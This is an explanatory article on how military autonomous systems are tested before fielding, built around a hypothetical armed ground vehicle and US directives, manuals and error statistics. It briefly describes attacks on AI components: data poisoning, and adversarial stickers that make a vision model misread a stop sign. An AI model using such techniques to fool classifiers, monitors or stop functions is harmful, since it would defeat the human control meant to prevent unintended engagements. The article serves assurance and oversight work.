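# Testing, verification and validation of military autonomous systems for navigation and target engagement

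## What is being tested, and what testing means

Military autonomous systems are machines that carry out a task, such as driving across country or attacking a target, without a human controlling them from moment to moment. Many are unarmed. Before a military fields one, it needs evidence that the machine will do its task without harming the wrong people. Engineers and test organisations collect that evidence through testing, verification and validation.

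The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and artificial intelligence (AI) as one means of carrying out the task. Testers therefore have to judge the whole machine on its mission, because a good score for one software component is little evidence that the machine can perform it. They also have to test what an operator would otherwise do. An army tests a crewed vehicle and trains its driver, who notices fog and slows down. An autonomous vehicle has to do both itself, so responsibility for safety moves from the user towards the designer, the developer and the tester.

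### The chain of functions

The example from here on is a hypothetical uncrewed ground vehicle for an army. It must travel 40 km at 60 km/h, or almost 17 metres per second, without satellite navigation, because the enemy jams the signals. At the end of the 40-minute trip, it may attack only armoured vehicles, and only inside a box 2 km wide. The vehicle needs seven functions to carry out this mission.

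| Function | What happens in the example vehicle | One way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cameras, radar and laser scanners turn the surroundings into data | Dust hides a ditch |
| Working out position | Software combines wheel turns, heading and known landmarks into an estimate of where the vehicle is | The wheels slip and the estimate runs ahead of the vehicle |
| Planning a route | Software computes a path and revises it around obstacles | The path crosses ground too soft for the vehicle's weight |
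| Detecting and classifying objects | Software marks objects in the sensor data and gives each one a type | A farm tractor gets the label "armoured vehicle" |
| Selecting a target | Software picks an object of the permitted type in the permitted place | The chosen tank stands outside the box |
| Engaging | The weapon aims and fires | A lorry drives into the line of fire |
| Stopping | The vehicle halts, or breaks off the attack, when a condition no longer holds | The stop command never arrives |

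The mislabelled tractor is a false detection, in which the system reports an object, or a type of object, that is not there. In a missed detection, the system fails to report an object that is there. To stop the autonomous function before it breaks a limit, designers often add a runtime monitor, a simpler and separately checked component that watches the function and overrides it.

The Department of Defense guidebook groups these functions into a four-stage loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting and deciding happen entirely in software, so simulation can test them cheaply, while observing and acting involve the physical world. The guidebook's main warning is that noise, delay or bad calibration in one stage can grow as it passes through the others, so a machine can fail even though every component works.

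If the example vehicle's compass has a constant, uncorrected error of 1.5 degrees, then after 40 km the vehicle is about 1,050 metres to one side of where its software places it. The software then checks each target against a box about a kilometre away from the one the commander drew. Even if every object the classifier picks is a tank, the vehicle can still attack tanks in a village that the commander meant to leave alone. That would be an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage.

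For the same reason, testers cannot calculate the vehicle's success rate by multiplying the scores of its components. If each of the seven functions succeeded in 99 per cent of missions, independently of the others, the vehicle would succeed in about 93 per cent. But fog degrades the cameras, which the vehicle uses to recognise both landmarks and tanks, so those functions tend to fail on the same missions. The success rate is then higher than 93 per cent on clear days and may be far lower in fog.

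### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American programmes, classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that this classification does not depend on technical sophistication.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. With the American Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, the gunner locks the seeker onto a tank, fires and takes cover, and the missile homes in without further help. People in the field call this arrangement "human in the loop".

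An operator-supervised weapon can select and engage targets itself, but the operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage ("human on the loop"). Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, has an automatic mode that detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles while the crew watch.

A fully autonomous weapon needs no operator after activation ("human out of the loop"). Israel's Harpy, the usual example, flies over an area, searches for radar emissions and dives onto the source. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that lethal autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development. Harpy is a weak counterexample because it homes on one narrow kind of signal.

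The directive's term "autonomous weapon system" covers both Phalanx and Harpy because each, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

The example vehicle also falls under that term, because the commander who chose the hour and drew the box did not select a target as the directive defines it. Under the directive, an operator can select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. A general class of target, or even one model of tank, does not count as a specific group, and "any armoured vehicle in the box" is a class. Adding a radio link with a stop button would make the vehicle operator-supervised. If the enemy jammed the link partway through the mission, the vehicle would keep that classification but no longer be supervised, so a test team has to try it with the link cut.

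Governments have not agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of a shared meaning a critical gap as the Pentagon hurries AI into its weapons. The definitions above come from the directive's January 2023 text. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS would go further and treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Testing one vehicle would then be too narrow, because the test would also have to cover the software that links the vehicle to other units' sensors and weapons.

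American targeting doctrine is moving in the same direction. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a 2026 Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that a revision approved in April describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. In the same story, a Pentagon official insists that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both can be true because the official was describing current systems.

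### Verification, validation and two kinds of test

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. A system that passes verification can still fail validation.

Suppose the specification for the example vehicle requires its position estimate to stay within 20 metres of the truth over 40 km on a dry gravel track. Engineers drive the track fifty times and the vehicle meets the requirement every time, which completes verification. A brigade then takes delivery in March, when the fields are mud. If the wheels slip by 2 per cent on average, the vehicle will be about 800 metres short of where it should stop when the wheel counter registers 40 km, unless another sensor corrects the estimate. This error can occur without a broken part or a dishonest test, because the requirement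 did not cover mud.

In its guidebook, the Department of Defense gives a similar example of an aircraft that navigates by GPS and was built for surveillance in a low-intensity conflict. Commanders then need it in a war where the enemy denies GPS. Needs often change like this after the specification is finished. With crewed systems, the users handle much of the change themselves. American aircrews, for instance, worked out how to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for buildings and other fixed targets. An autonomous system has no crew to improvise, so testers have to find out whether it will work in the new role.

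Militaries divide testing into developmental and operational tests. Developmental tests take place during design, to find faults and measure performance against the specification. In operational tests, typical users run the system in realistic conditions, to judge whether it is fit for its mission. For the example vehicle, a developmental test might be an engineer logging position error on an instrumented course. An operational test might give ordinary soldiers the vehicle, a map and a deadline, while another unit jams radios and parks decoys in the box. Most verification happens in developmental tests and most validation in operational tests, though the division is not strict.

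Both kinds refer to the system's operating conditions, which are the stated places, weather, light, speeds, targets and opposition for which the military approves it. (Developers of self-driving cars call these the "operational design domain".) The operating conditions in the example did not include mud, and a good operational test would have exposed that omission before the brigade discovered it.

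The Department of Defense has traditionally run its tests in sequence, starting with the contractor's tests, then developmental tests, then operational tests. It now wants them to overlap, with testers involved while engineers are still writing the requirements. The reason is that unless engineers build in a way to record what the software perceived and why it chose an action, a later test can show that the vehicle went wrong but not which step failed.

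### Rules and learned components

The example vehicle might use a hand-written rule to brake when an obstacle is closer than 40 metres. A tester can read the rule, see that it depends on one number, and try obstacles at 39 and 41 metres. To recognise tanks, the vehicle would almost certainly use a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers, using many labelled pictures, until the program gives the right answers. None of the numbers represents "tank", and there is no threshold to test from both sides.

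No one can write a complete specification for the network, either. It would have to cover every armoured vehicle at every angle, including vehicles that are under nets, half hidden behind a barn, burnt out, or captured and repainted. The Department of Defense illustrates the difficulty with a much simpler machine, a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything. The requirement "the arm shall not contact objects" forbids it to touch the tool. If engineers list the objects to avoid, the arm will encounter one that isn't on the list. If they require only that the arm behave safely, the tester has nothing to measure. Requirements for autonomous systems are due before anyone knows the details of the scenarios those systems will face.

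A system learns from its training data what the specification leaves undefined, and it can learn the wrong thing. In one of the guidebook's examples, a network meant to recognise stop signs has instead learned to detect a certain shade of red, so the vehicle brakes for anything of that colour. The network would still score very well on any test set in which only stop signs are red. The problem is worse for weapons because large, representative sets of images of an adversary's equipment in combat are hard to get.

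Algorithms can also make sudden errors on unfamiliar inputs, a problem that Cummings (2021) calls brittleness in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*. A brittle algorithm works within a narrow set of assumptions and fails when its surroundings shift slightly outside them. Her examples include lane markings partly covered by snow, a traffic sign behind a branch, and a motorcycle lying on its side after an accident. In one experiment she cites, researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a vision algorithm read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Cummings attributes brittleness to a lack of top-down reasoning, which people use to fill in from context what they cannot see clearly. She doubts that collecting more images will solve the problem, since each new sensor or condition requires more of them.

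Her examples are from 2020 or earlier and are little evidence of how often a current network errs. But testers still face the same difficulty, because even if a newer network reads the stickered sign correctly, nobody can tell from its code which other small change would make it fail. Such a weakness is a latent failure, a fault that stays hidden until an untested combination of conditions triggers it.

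The guidebook names ten weather factors, from humidity to sun angle, which make 59,049 combinations with only three settings each. Its eight terrain factors, also with three settings each, raise the total to about 387 million, without counting enemies, bystanders or friendly troops. The department itself estimates billions to trillions of combinations. A tester can try only a tiny share of these and must infer how the system will behave in the rest. Inference is fairly safe for a simple rule, because someone who knows the rule knows what it will do between two test points, but for a neural network the tester has to assume what happens between them.

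The contrast has limits, because large hand-written programs can also be nearly impossible to analyse in full, according to the guidebook. Cummings cites the groundings of the Boeing 737 MAX, which were caused by problems in conventional control software on a type of aircraft that had flown for over fifty years. Some networks also keep learning after delivery, so the system in the field may differ from the version that passed its tests.

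### Why self-driving cars serve as a comparison

Self-driving cars are the civilian vehicles most similar to the example vehicle. They carry cameras, radar and laser scanners, estimate their own position, plan a path, classify objects with neural networks, and travel at similar speeds. Degraded visibility affects both in the same way. The term means fog, rain, snow, dust, smoke, glare or darkness that reduces what sensors can detect.

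Failures of automated road vehicles are also public. Companies that run these vehicles on American roads must report crashes to the federal regulator, and investigators publish findings on some of them. Cummings could therefore draw on specific cases, including fatal crashes of Teslas on Autopilot, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car, and a driverless shuttle that stood still while a lorry slowly backed into its space, because the shuttle could not reverse. In the Tesla and Uber crashes, the human who was supposed to be supervising was not paying attention. This is directly relevant to how much protection a human operator provides when supervising a weapon.

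Comparable accounts of military failures are scarce. Armed forces rarely publish detailed test results, and even their general procedures are not always public. According to NDTV, the latest publicly available edition of US joint targeting doctrine is from 2018 and is outdated.

The road record of self-driving cars has to be read with their differences from military systems in mind. A car mostly keeps to mapped and marked roads, usually has satellite signals, and can often pull over when its software cannot interpret a scene. It never has to select a target. Other drivers may be careless, but very few try to make the car fail, whereas the crew of a tank inside the 2 km box will use nets, smoke and decoys to make the military system fail.

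## What the evidence has to show before fielding

In the United States, the rules for testing a weapon with autonomous functions come mainly from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which supplied the definitions above. The current version, issued in January 2023, replaced one from 2012. It applies to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so both a Javelin missile and the example vehicle must undergo the testing it prescribes. A 2024 manual on operational testing and the 2025 guidebook on developmental testing provide much of the detail.

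### Which text applies

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required an update to the directive by 3 September. The department did not appear to have published one by early December, although it may have a version that is not public. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's timetable for a new command that should start operating by October 2027. The milestones it lists include choosing a commander, setting up career fields and talking to Congress, but not a new weapons directive. The 2023 text is therefore still the one to use.

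The update must be consistent with the White House memorandum, which gives some indication of what may change. The memorandum requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions". That is broader than the ethical principles in the 2023 directive, under which the department tests an AI capability within its defined uses. A test team might now have to drive the example vehicle through mud even if the army had approved it only for gravel. No team can test every condition outside the intended ones, so the most it could realistically show is that the vehicle recognises unfamiliar ground and slows down or stops.

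The memorandum also ordered the department and the intelligence agencies to submit, within 120 days, standard methods for testing national-security AI. Two White House officials review the methods before any publication, so some may remain classified.

### What the weapon has to do

The Department of Defense directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each shot. The department relies on testing, training and doctrine to establish beforehand that the weapon will do what its commander intends.

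One requirement is that the weapon functions as anticipated in realistic surroundings against adversaries who adapt. In a trial of the example vehicle, the opposing unit should be free to watch the vehicle, work out what fools it and try again the next morning, rather than park the same six plywood decoys in the box every day. The countermeasures only have to be "realistic and practicable", so designers don't have to plan for implausible ones. Someone still has to judge what a real enemy could do, and the enemy may change its methods within weeks of the vehicle's arrival.

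The weapon also has to keep each engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The weapon safety of an armed vehicle therefore depends on its navigation. With the compass error described earlier, the vehicle could be about a kilometre outside the box while its software placed it inside. A rule against firing outside the box would not prevent the attack, because it relies on the same wrong position estimate. Testers have to find out whether the vehicle can detect that its estimate has become unreliable, for example because landmarks no longer appear where the map puts them. They also have to check that it then breaks off by itself, because it cannot get input from an operator while the enemy jams the radio.

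Finally, the weapon has to be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Probability and consequences can require different evidence. Better recognition software makes a mistaken attack on a lorry less likely, while a smaller warhead limits the harm if one happens anyway.

### Changes after the first tests

Tests of an AI weapon have to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms using new input data. Suppose soldiers discover that the example vehicle mistakes a local make of tractor for an armoured vehicle. Engineers should be able to collect pictures of the tractor, retrain the network and send out the correction before the vehicle attacks a farmer.

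The Department of Defense directive requires appropriate testing of every change made after the initial operational test, to show that the change has not weakened critical safety features. Retraining adjusts many of a neural network's parameters, so a correction for tractors can alter how the network labels buses. If retraining takes two days and retesting takes three months, soldiers wait more than three months for the correction. To address this, the department calls for automated tests, including simulation, whenever feasible. How much simulation helps depends on whether it reproduces the error that matters.

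Testers also have to look for new operating states and new transitions between states. The example vehicle might have four states: driving, searching, attacking and halted. A table called a state transition matrix records which state can follow which. In the approved version, the vehicle might always have to search before it attacks. If an update lets it go straight from driving to attacking, it can attack without first checking its target. Such a change may require another operational test of the whole system, even if every component still passes its own tests.

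A supplier could bypass all this by changing the software without telling anyone. The White House memorandum therefore requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on unless officials know about the change and approve it.

### Failure and unintended engagement

The Department of Defense directive defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as designed. The causes include coding errors and malfunctions, but also human error, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A manufacturer therefore cannot discount a bad result because enemy deception or operator error caused it.

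An unintended engagement, as defined earlier, is narrower than a failure. If the example vehicle drives past a tank without detecting it, the vehicle has failed but has not caused an unintended engagement, as it would by destroying a tractor. The term also covers unacceptable collateral damage, meaning damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent.

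Because the definition depends on intention, testers need the intended targets in writing before a trial starts. Otherwise someone can decide afterwards that whatever the vehicle hit was an acceptable target. The definition also leaves out mistakes by the commander. If faulty intelligence leads a commander to order an attack on a building full of civilians, a weapon that hits the building has worked as intended, and no test of the weapon would reveal the commander's mistake.

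The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. This does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. If designers raise the certainty that the network must reach before the vehicle fires, the vehicle will attack fewer tractors but miss more tanks. A test report that gives only one of these error rates can make a poor design look good.

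### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 version required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that weapons met these standards. The 2023 policy section requires the same measures to "provide sufficient confidence". Read literally, the older wording required more than any test programme could deliver, since testers can try only a tiny share of the possible conditions.

The new wording fits what tests can do, but it leaves officials to judge how much confidence is enough, and people disagree about that. It is also inconsistent with the directive's section on testing, whose stated purpose is still "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. The new wording alone doesn't show that the department now accepts weaker evidence, because that depends on which test results officials accept.

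### Who checks the evidence

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

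The Department of Defense directive requires reviewers to check a weapon's design and test plans before development. Before fielding, they must verify that tests covered realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, that trained operators understand its controls, and that someone will monitor it in service for changes in its surroundings, data and use.

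Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles against incoming objects. Phalanx is exempt because it shoots at missiles while a crew supervises. The example vehicle needs the review because it searches for armoured vehicles to attack. Exempt weapons must still undergo the testing.

Approval covers a particular version of a weapon and its intended use. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Sending the example vehicle from open farmland into a town would probably require a new review, even with the same software.

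Fielding means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use rather than for testing, exercises or experiments. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the military would test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A combat trial looks like operational use, in which case it would need approval beforehand, but the directive doesn't address such trials.

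### What the directive leaves open

The Department of Defense directive sets no numerical threshold for reliability or unintended engagements. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds are set. Officials have to match the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement.

A single acceptable error rate would not suit every weapon, because a gun that fires at missiles over open sea can do less harm by mistake than a vehicle hunting for targets near a village. Even for one weapon, the rate has to be judged against how much the weapon is used. If one mission in 1,000 ends in an unintended engagement, a single vehicle may complete its service without one, but a fleet of 200 vehicles, each making one mission a day, would produce about six a month. Without a fixed threshold, however, a programme can choose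 its standard after seeing its results. Writing the figure into the test plan beforehand would prevent this, but the directive doesn't explicitly require it.

The directive also omits unarmed platforms, which excludes much autonomous navigation. An uncrewed supply lorry could use the same cameras, maps and driving software as the example vehicle and travel at the same 60 km/h. It could still run over a child, but the three officials would not review it, although other acquisition and safety rules apply. If the army later mounted a weapon on the lorry, engineers might find that nobody had recorded the navigation data needed for the officials' review.

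In cases of urgent military need, the directive also allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review at the request of one of the senior officials involved. A waiver removes the requirement that senior officials outside the programme verify the results before fielding. The duty to test remains because it is in a separate section, and the services must still arrange a legal review. The directive doesn't define "urgent", limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to publish it.

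The department is shortening approvals for counter-drone systems without using that waiver. Under a memo Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, while others finish the longer-term documents (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Hegseth reissued the guidance in corrected form in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

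Reusing evidence this way saves months if the conditions are the same. For a learned component, though, testers may not know which changes matter. A new background of snow or red soil may affect a camera's performance more than a new engine affects the vehicle's.

### What testers have to do in practice

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (5000.101, 2024) sets out procedures for carrying out these general duties. It applies to autonomous and AI-enabled systems whether or not they carry weapons, so it partly closes the gap for unarmed systems such as the supply lorry. Live fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is.

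Much of the manual concerns who may see which data. Developers use training data to fit the model and validation data to adjust its settings. They share a further test set with the government's testers, so that both measure the model the same way. The testers also keep an independent test set, which developers may not see and which must have no item in common with the other sets. Without this separation, a network could score well on the example vehicle's test by memorising the test tanks, or engineers could keep adjusting it until it passed.

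The independent set has to contain both conditions like those in training and new ones, which engineers call "out-of-distribution" samples. For the example vehicle, the new samples might show tanks under a type of netting absent from the training pictures. The set may include synthetic as well as real images. It should also grow over time, because a fixed set gradually loses its value as developers learn from the failures it reveals.

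The Department of Defense manual also has testers consider the effects of compressing the model or converting it for different hardware when they evaluate it as part of the whole system. A network that recognises tanks on a laboratory server may need such changes before it fits on the vehicle's computer, and the changed version will select the targets. Repeated training on the same data can also produce different models, so a good result for one trained version doesn't automatically apply to the next.

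Testers also subject a system to attacks on its AI. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the developer's training or test data. In evasion, the attacker presents an input that the system misreads, as with the stickers on the stop sign. These tests give some evidence of how the system would perform against the adaptive adversary in the directive, but only for attacks the team has thought of.

The manual requires support for monitoring after fielding, such as automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Testers have to make it possible to detect data drift in good time. Data drift occurs when the inputs in service move away from those in the tests. The vehicle could, for instance, record that its camera images now contain more smoke than in any trial.

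The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Engineers often use this method to teach robots to move. The directive would not cover an unarmed vehicle that learned to cross rough ground this way, and the manual would not cover its learned driving. The department plans to extend the manual when its test procedures mature. The operational test office can also approve exceptions for programmes it oversees.

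The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook covers earlier testing and makes recommendations, which programmes need not follow. It recommends building an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. For the example vehicle, the top claim might be that it attacks only inside the box. Separate claims about its position, map and stop function would support the top claim, each with test results attached. If the only evidence about position came from dry gravel, a reviewer could see which claims lacked support in mud.

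The guidebook also recommends failure path testing, adversarial testing and instruments that record the software's reasoning. But it acknowledges that the department's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are neither comprehensive nor mature. This weakens the evidence for one of the directive's central duties, because engineers can measure how quickly the vehicle obeys a stop command but have no established measure of whether its commander exercised an appropriate level of judgement when sending it out.

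Programmes do not always follow the department's guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials from ten military AI projects. Four said that their requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, senior officials must verify monitoring, among other things, before they approve an autonomous weapon, and a programme without a monitoring plan will have trouble producing that evidence.

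### What a legal reviewer needs

Lawyers have to review the purchase or modification of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon for consistency with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. For weapons that need senior approval, the Department of Defense directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding.

Many other countries have a treaty duty to do this. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each state party to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United Kingdom is a party, while the United States is not and reviews weapons under its own policy. Unlike the American directive, the UK Ministry of Defence's rulebook for dependable AI, JSP 936, covers AI across defence and not only in weapons.

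The words "some or all circumstances" matter for autonomous weapons. The example vehicle might be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful in a town, because attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. A soldier firing a rifle makes that distinction, but in the example vehicle the classifier makes part of it, so the lawyer needs data on the classifier's mistakes.

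A single accuracy score would mislead the lawyer. The Department of Defense manual defines accuracy as the percentage of all predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds, and precision is the share of its "target" labels that are correct. Suppose the vehicle correctly labels 95 per cent of armoured vehicles as targets but also gives that label to 2 per cent of civilian vehicles. The results in two different boxes would be as follows.

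| | Farmland | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles present | 10 | 2 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 200 | 1,000 |
| Armoured vehicles correctly labelled, on average | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Civilian vehicles labelled "armoured", on average | 4 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Precision | 70% | 9% |

The same network is equally accurate in both places, but in the town about ten of every eleven objects it labels as targets are civilian. A lawyer who saw only the 98 per cent figure could approve the vehicle for a place where most of its attacks would hit civilians.

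The lawyer therefore needs error rates for each type of object, such as tractors, buses and ambulances, at each distance and in each kind of visibility. These rates should come from data the developer has not seen. The lawyer also needs an estimate of how many civilian vehicles will be in the area, and evidence of what the weapon does when its confidence in a classification is low.

Some legal questions do not depend on the error rate. An armoured ambulance is an armoured vehicle, but the law protects it while it does medical work, and it also protects a tank crew that is trying to surrender. If the designers defined the target only as "armoured vehicle", the network could label the ambulance and the tank correctly, and attacking either would still be unlawful. Testers should include such cases even though the specification leaves them out.

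Under the 2026 counter-drone memo, lawyers should complete a weapon review within ten days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov. The deadline is workable if testers have already broken down the error rates. Otherwise, the lawyer may have to choose between delaying the weapon and relying on an average error rate.

### Turning the duties into testable claims

The table restates the duties as claims about the example vehicle that a trial could disprove. The figures are invented, and a real programme would have to choose and justify its own before testing.

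| Duty | Testable claim about the example vehicle | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries | It completes at least 80% of missions while an opposing unit jams signals and changes its decoys daily | Success falls below 80% once the unit learns what fools the vehicle |
| Keep engagements within time and area | It fires only inside the box and within 60 minutes of departure, according to an independent position recorder | It fires one shot outside either limit |
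| Stop or obtain operator input | When it can no longer place itself within 100 metres, it breaks off within 2 seconds, even with the radio link cut | It continues the attack using an unreliable position |
| Minimise failures that lead to unintended engagements | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions in the approved conditions end in an unintended engagement | Trials show a higher rate, or are too few to support the claim |
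| Allow appropriate human judgement | Trained commanders identify at least 95% of the test missions that fall outside the vehicle's approved conditions | Commanders send it into conditions where it has not passed its tests |
| Resist unauthorised control | A team of government hackers cannot redirect it or disable its stop function in four weeks | The team changes the target box without detection |
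| Permit rapid reprogramming | Engineers correct a newly found labelling error, retest the network and load the correction within 7 days | The correction arrives late or creates a new error |
| Retest after changes | Each new version passes all the earlier safety tests, and testers have examined every new operating state | An update allows an attack without the search step |
| Monitor the system in service | Its records alert the unit within one day when visibility is worse than in any test | It operates for a week in untested smoke before anyone notices |
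| Comply with the law of war | For every civilian vehicle type and visibility level, the error rate stays below the limit in the legal review | The average passes, but the rate for buses in fog does not |

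## How many trials it takes to show that a failure is rare

One testable claim about the example vehicle was that fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions in its approved conditions end in an unintended engagement. Suppose testers send it on 60 live missions and it never attacks the wrong object. A vehicle that did so on one mission in 20 would still have an almost 5 per cent chance of completing all 60 without a mistake. The clean record is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 20, but it is not nearly enough to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

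### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that a mission ends in failure. If p is the same on every mission and the missions are independent, the probability of no failures in n missions is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system completes 60 missions without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its probability of failure per mission is 4.9 per cent. For a large number of missions n, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 patients. With 10 trials, the rule gives 30 per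 cent, while the exact limit is 26 per cent.

Testers can also rearrange the formula to find how many failure-free missions they need. The table assumes that each mission covers 40 km and takes 40 minutes.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean missions | Distance | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (95% reliability) | 59 | 2,360 km | 39 hours |
| 1% (99% reliability) | 299 | 11,960 km | 199 hours |
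| 0.1% (99.9% reliability) | 2,995 | 119,800 km | 1,997 hours |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 120 million km | About 2 million hours |

The 95 per cent figure means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a test of this length would produce at least one failure at least 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that this particular vehicle's failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

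A test that allows no failures can also fail good vehicles. A vehicle that fails once in 3,000 missions has a third of the claimed failure rate, but it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 2,995 missions without a failure. Testers can allow one failure if they run about 4,740 missions, or two if they run about 6,290. Before they start, they have to choose how many failures to allow, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad vehicle several chances to pass.

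Correcting the system during testing can also invalidate earlier trials. If engineers retrain the recognition network after mission 1,500, the first 1,500 missions tested a different network. A strict tester would restart the count from zero. To keep counting the earlier missions, a tester has to explain why the retraining could not have made the vehicle worse in the conditions those missions covered.

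Even the 1-in-1,000 claim may be too weak for the fleet of 200 vehicles described earlier, which makes 73,000 missions a year. To show that the fleet would average less than one unintended engagement a year, testers would need about 219,000 clean missions, which would take the whole fleet three years. Testing would take the same time for a fleet of any size.

### Conditions multiply the number

The calculations so far treat all missions as alike. Suppose the army wants evidence for three kinds of light (day, dusk, night), three kinds of air (clear, rain, smoke), three kinds of ground (gravel, mud, snow) and three kinds of target (in the open, under a net, half hidden). That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Running 59 missions in each would take 4,779 missions and rule out only a 5 per cent failure rate in each combination. Ruling out 0.1 per cent would take 242,595 missions.

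A vehicle that comfortably meets the 5 per cent requirement would also be very unlikely to pass. If it failed on 1 per cent of missions in every combination, testers would expect about 48 failures across roughly 36 of the 81 combinations.

The alternative that needs fewer missions is to mix the conditions and report one overall figure. If six of the 60 failure-free missions took place in smoke, the upper limit on the failure rate in smoke is 39 per cent. Running all 60 on the same clear day would be worse, because the army would have no missions in smoke. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that repeating the same test mainly shows how much a system varies under those conditions, and it calls for a series of tests that covers the range of conditions.

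### Designed experiments and what they assume

Designed experiments reduce the number of missions by testing only selected combinations. With four factors at three levels each, a standard plan uses nine of the 81 combinations but still includes every pair of levels from different factors exactly once, so night is tested with mud and smoke with netting. At 59 missions per combination, the total is 531. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing lists combinatorial testing, which chooses cases in this way, among its methods.

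The plan will expose a fault that always appears when two particular conditions coincide. If a fault appears only when three coincide, such as night, smoke and netting, testers will probably miss it, because the nine combinations include only a third of the possible triples.

Testers need a statistical model to estimate performance in the other 72 combinations. In the simplest model, each condition has its own effect on performance and the effects add up. Testers then have to estimate only nine numbers instead of 81: one baseline and two for each factor. But effects don't always add up. Suppose the vehicle has a camera and a heat sensor. Smoke blocks the camera's view, but the heat sensor can still detect the tank. An insulating net hides the tank's heat, but its shape is still visible to the camera. When there is both smoke and a net, the vehicle detects nothing. This pair appears in only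 one of the nine tested combinations, so testers would see the failure, but they would need more missions to tell whether the pair caused it or the light and ground in that combination did.

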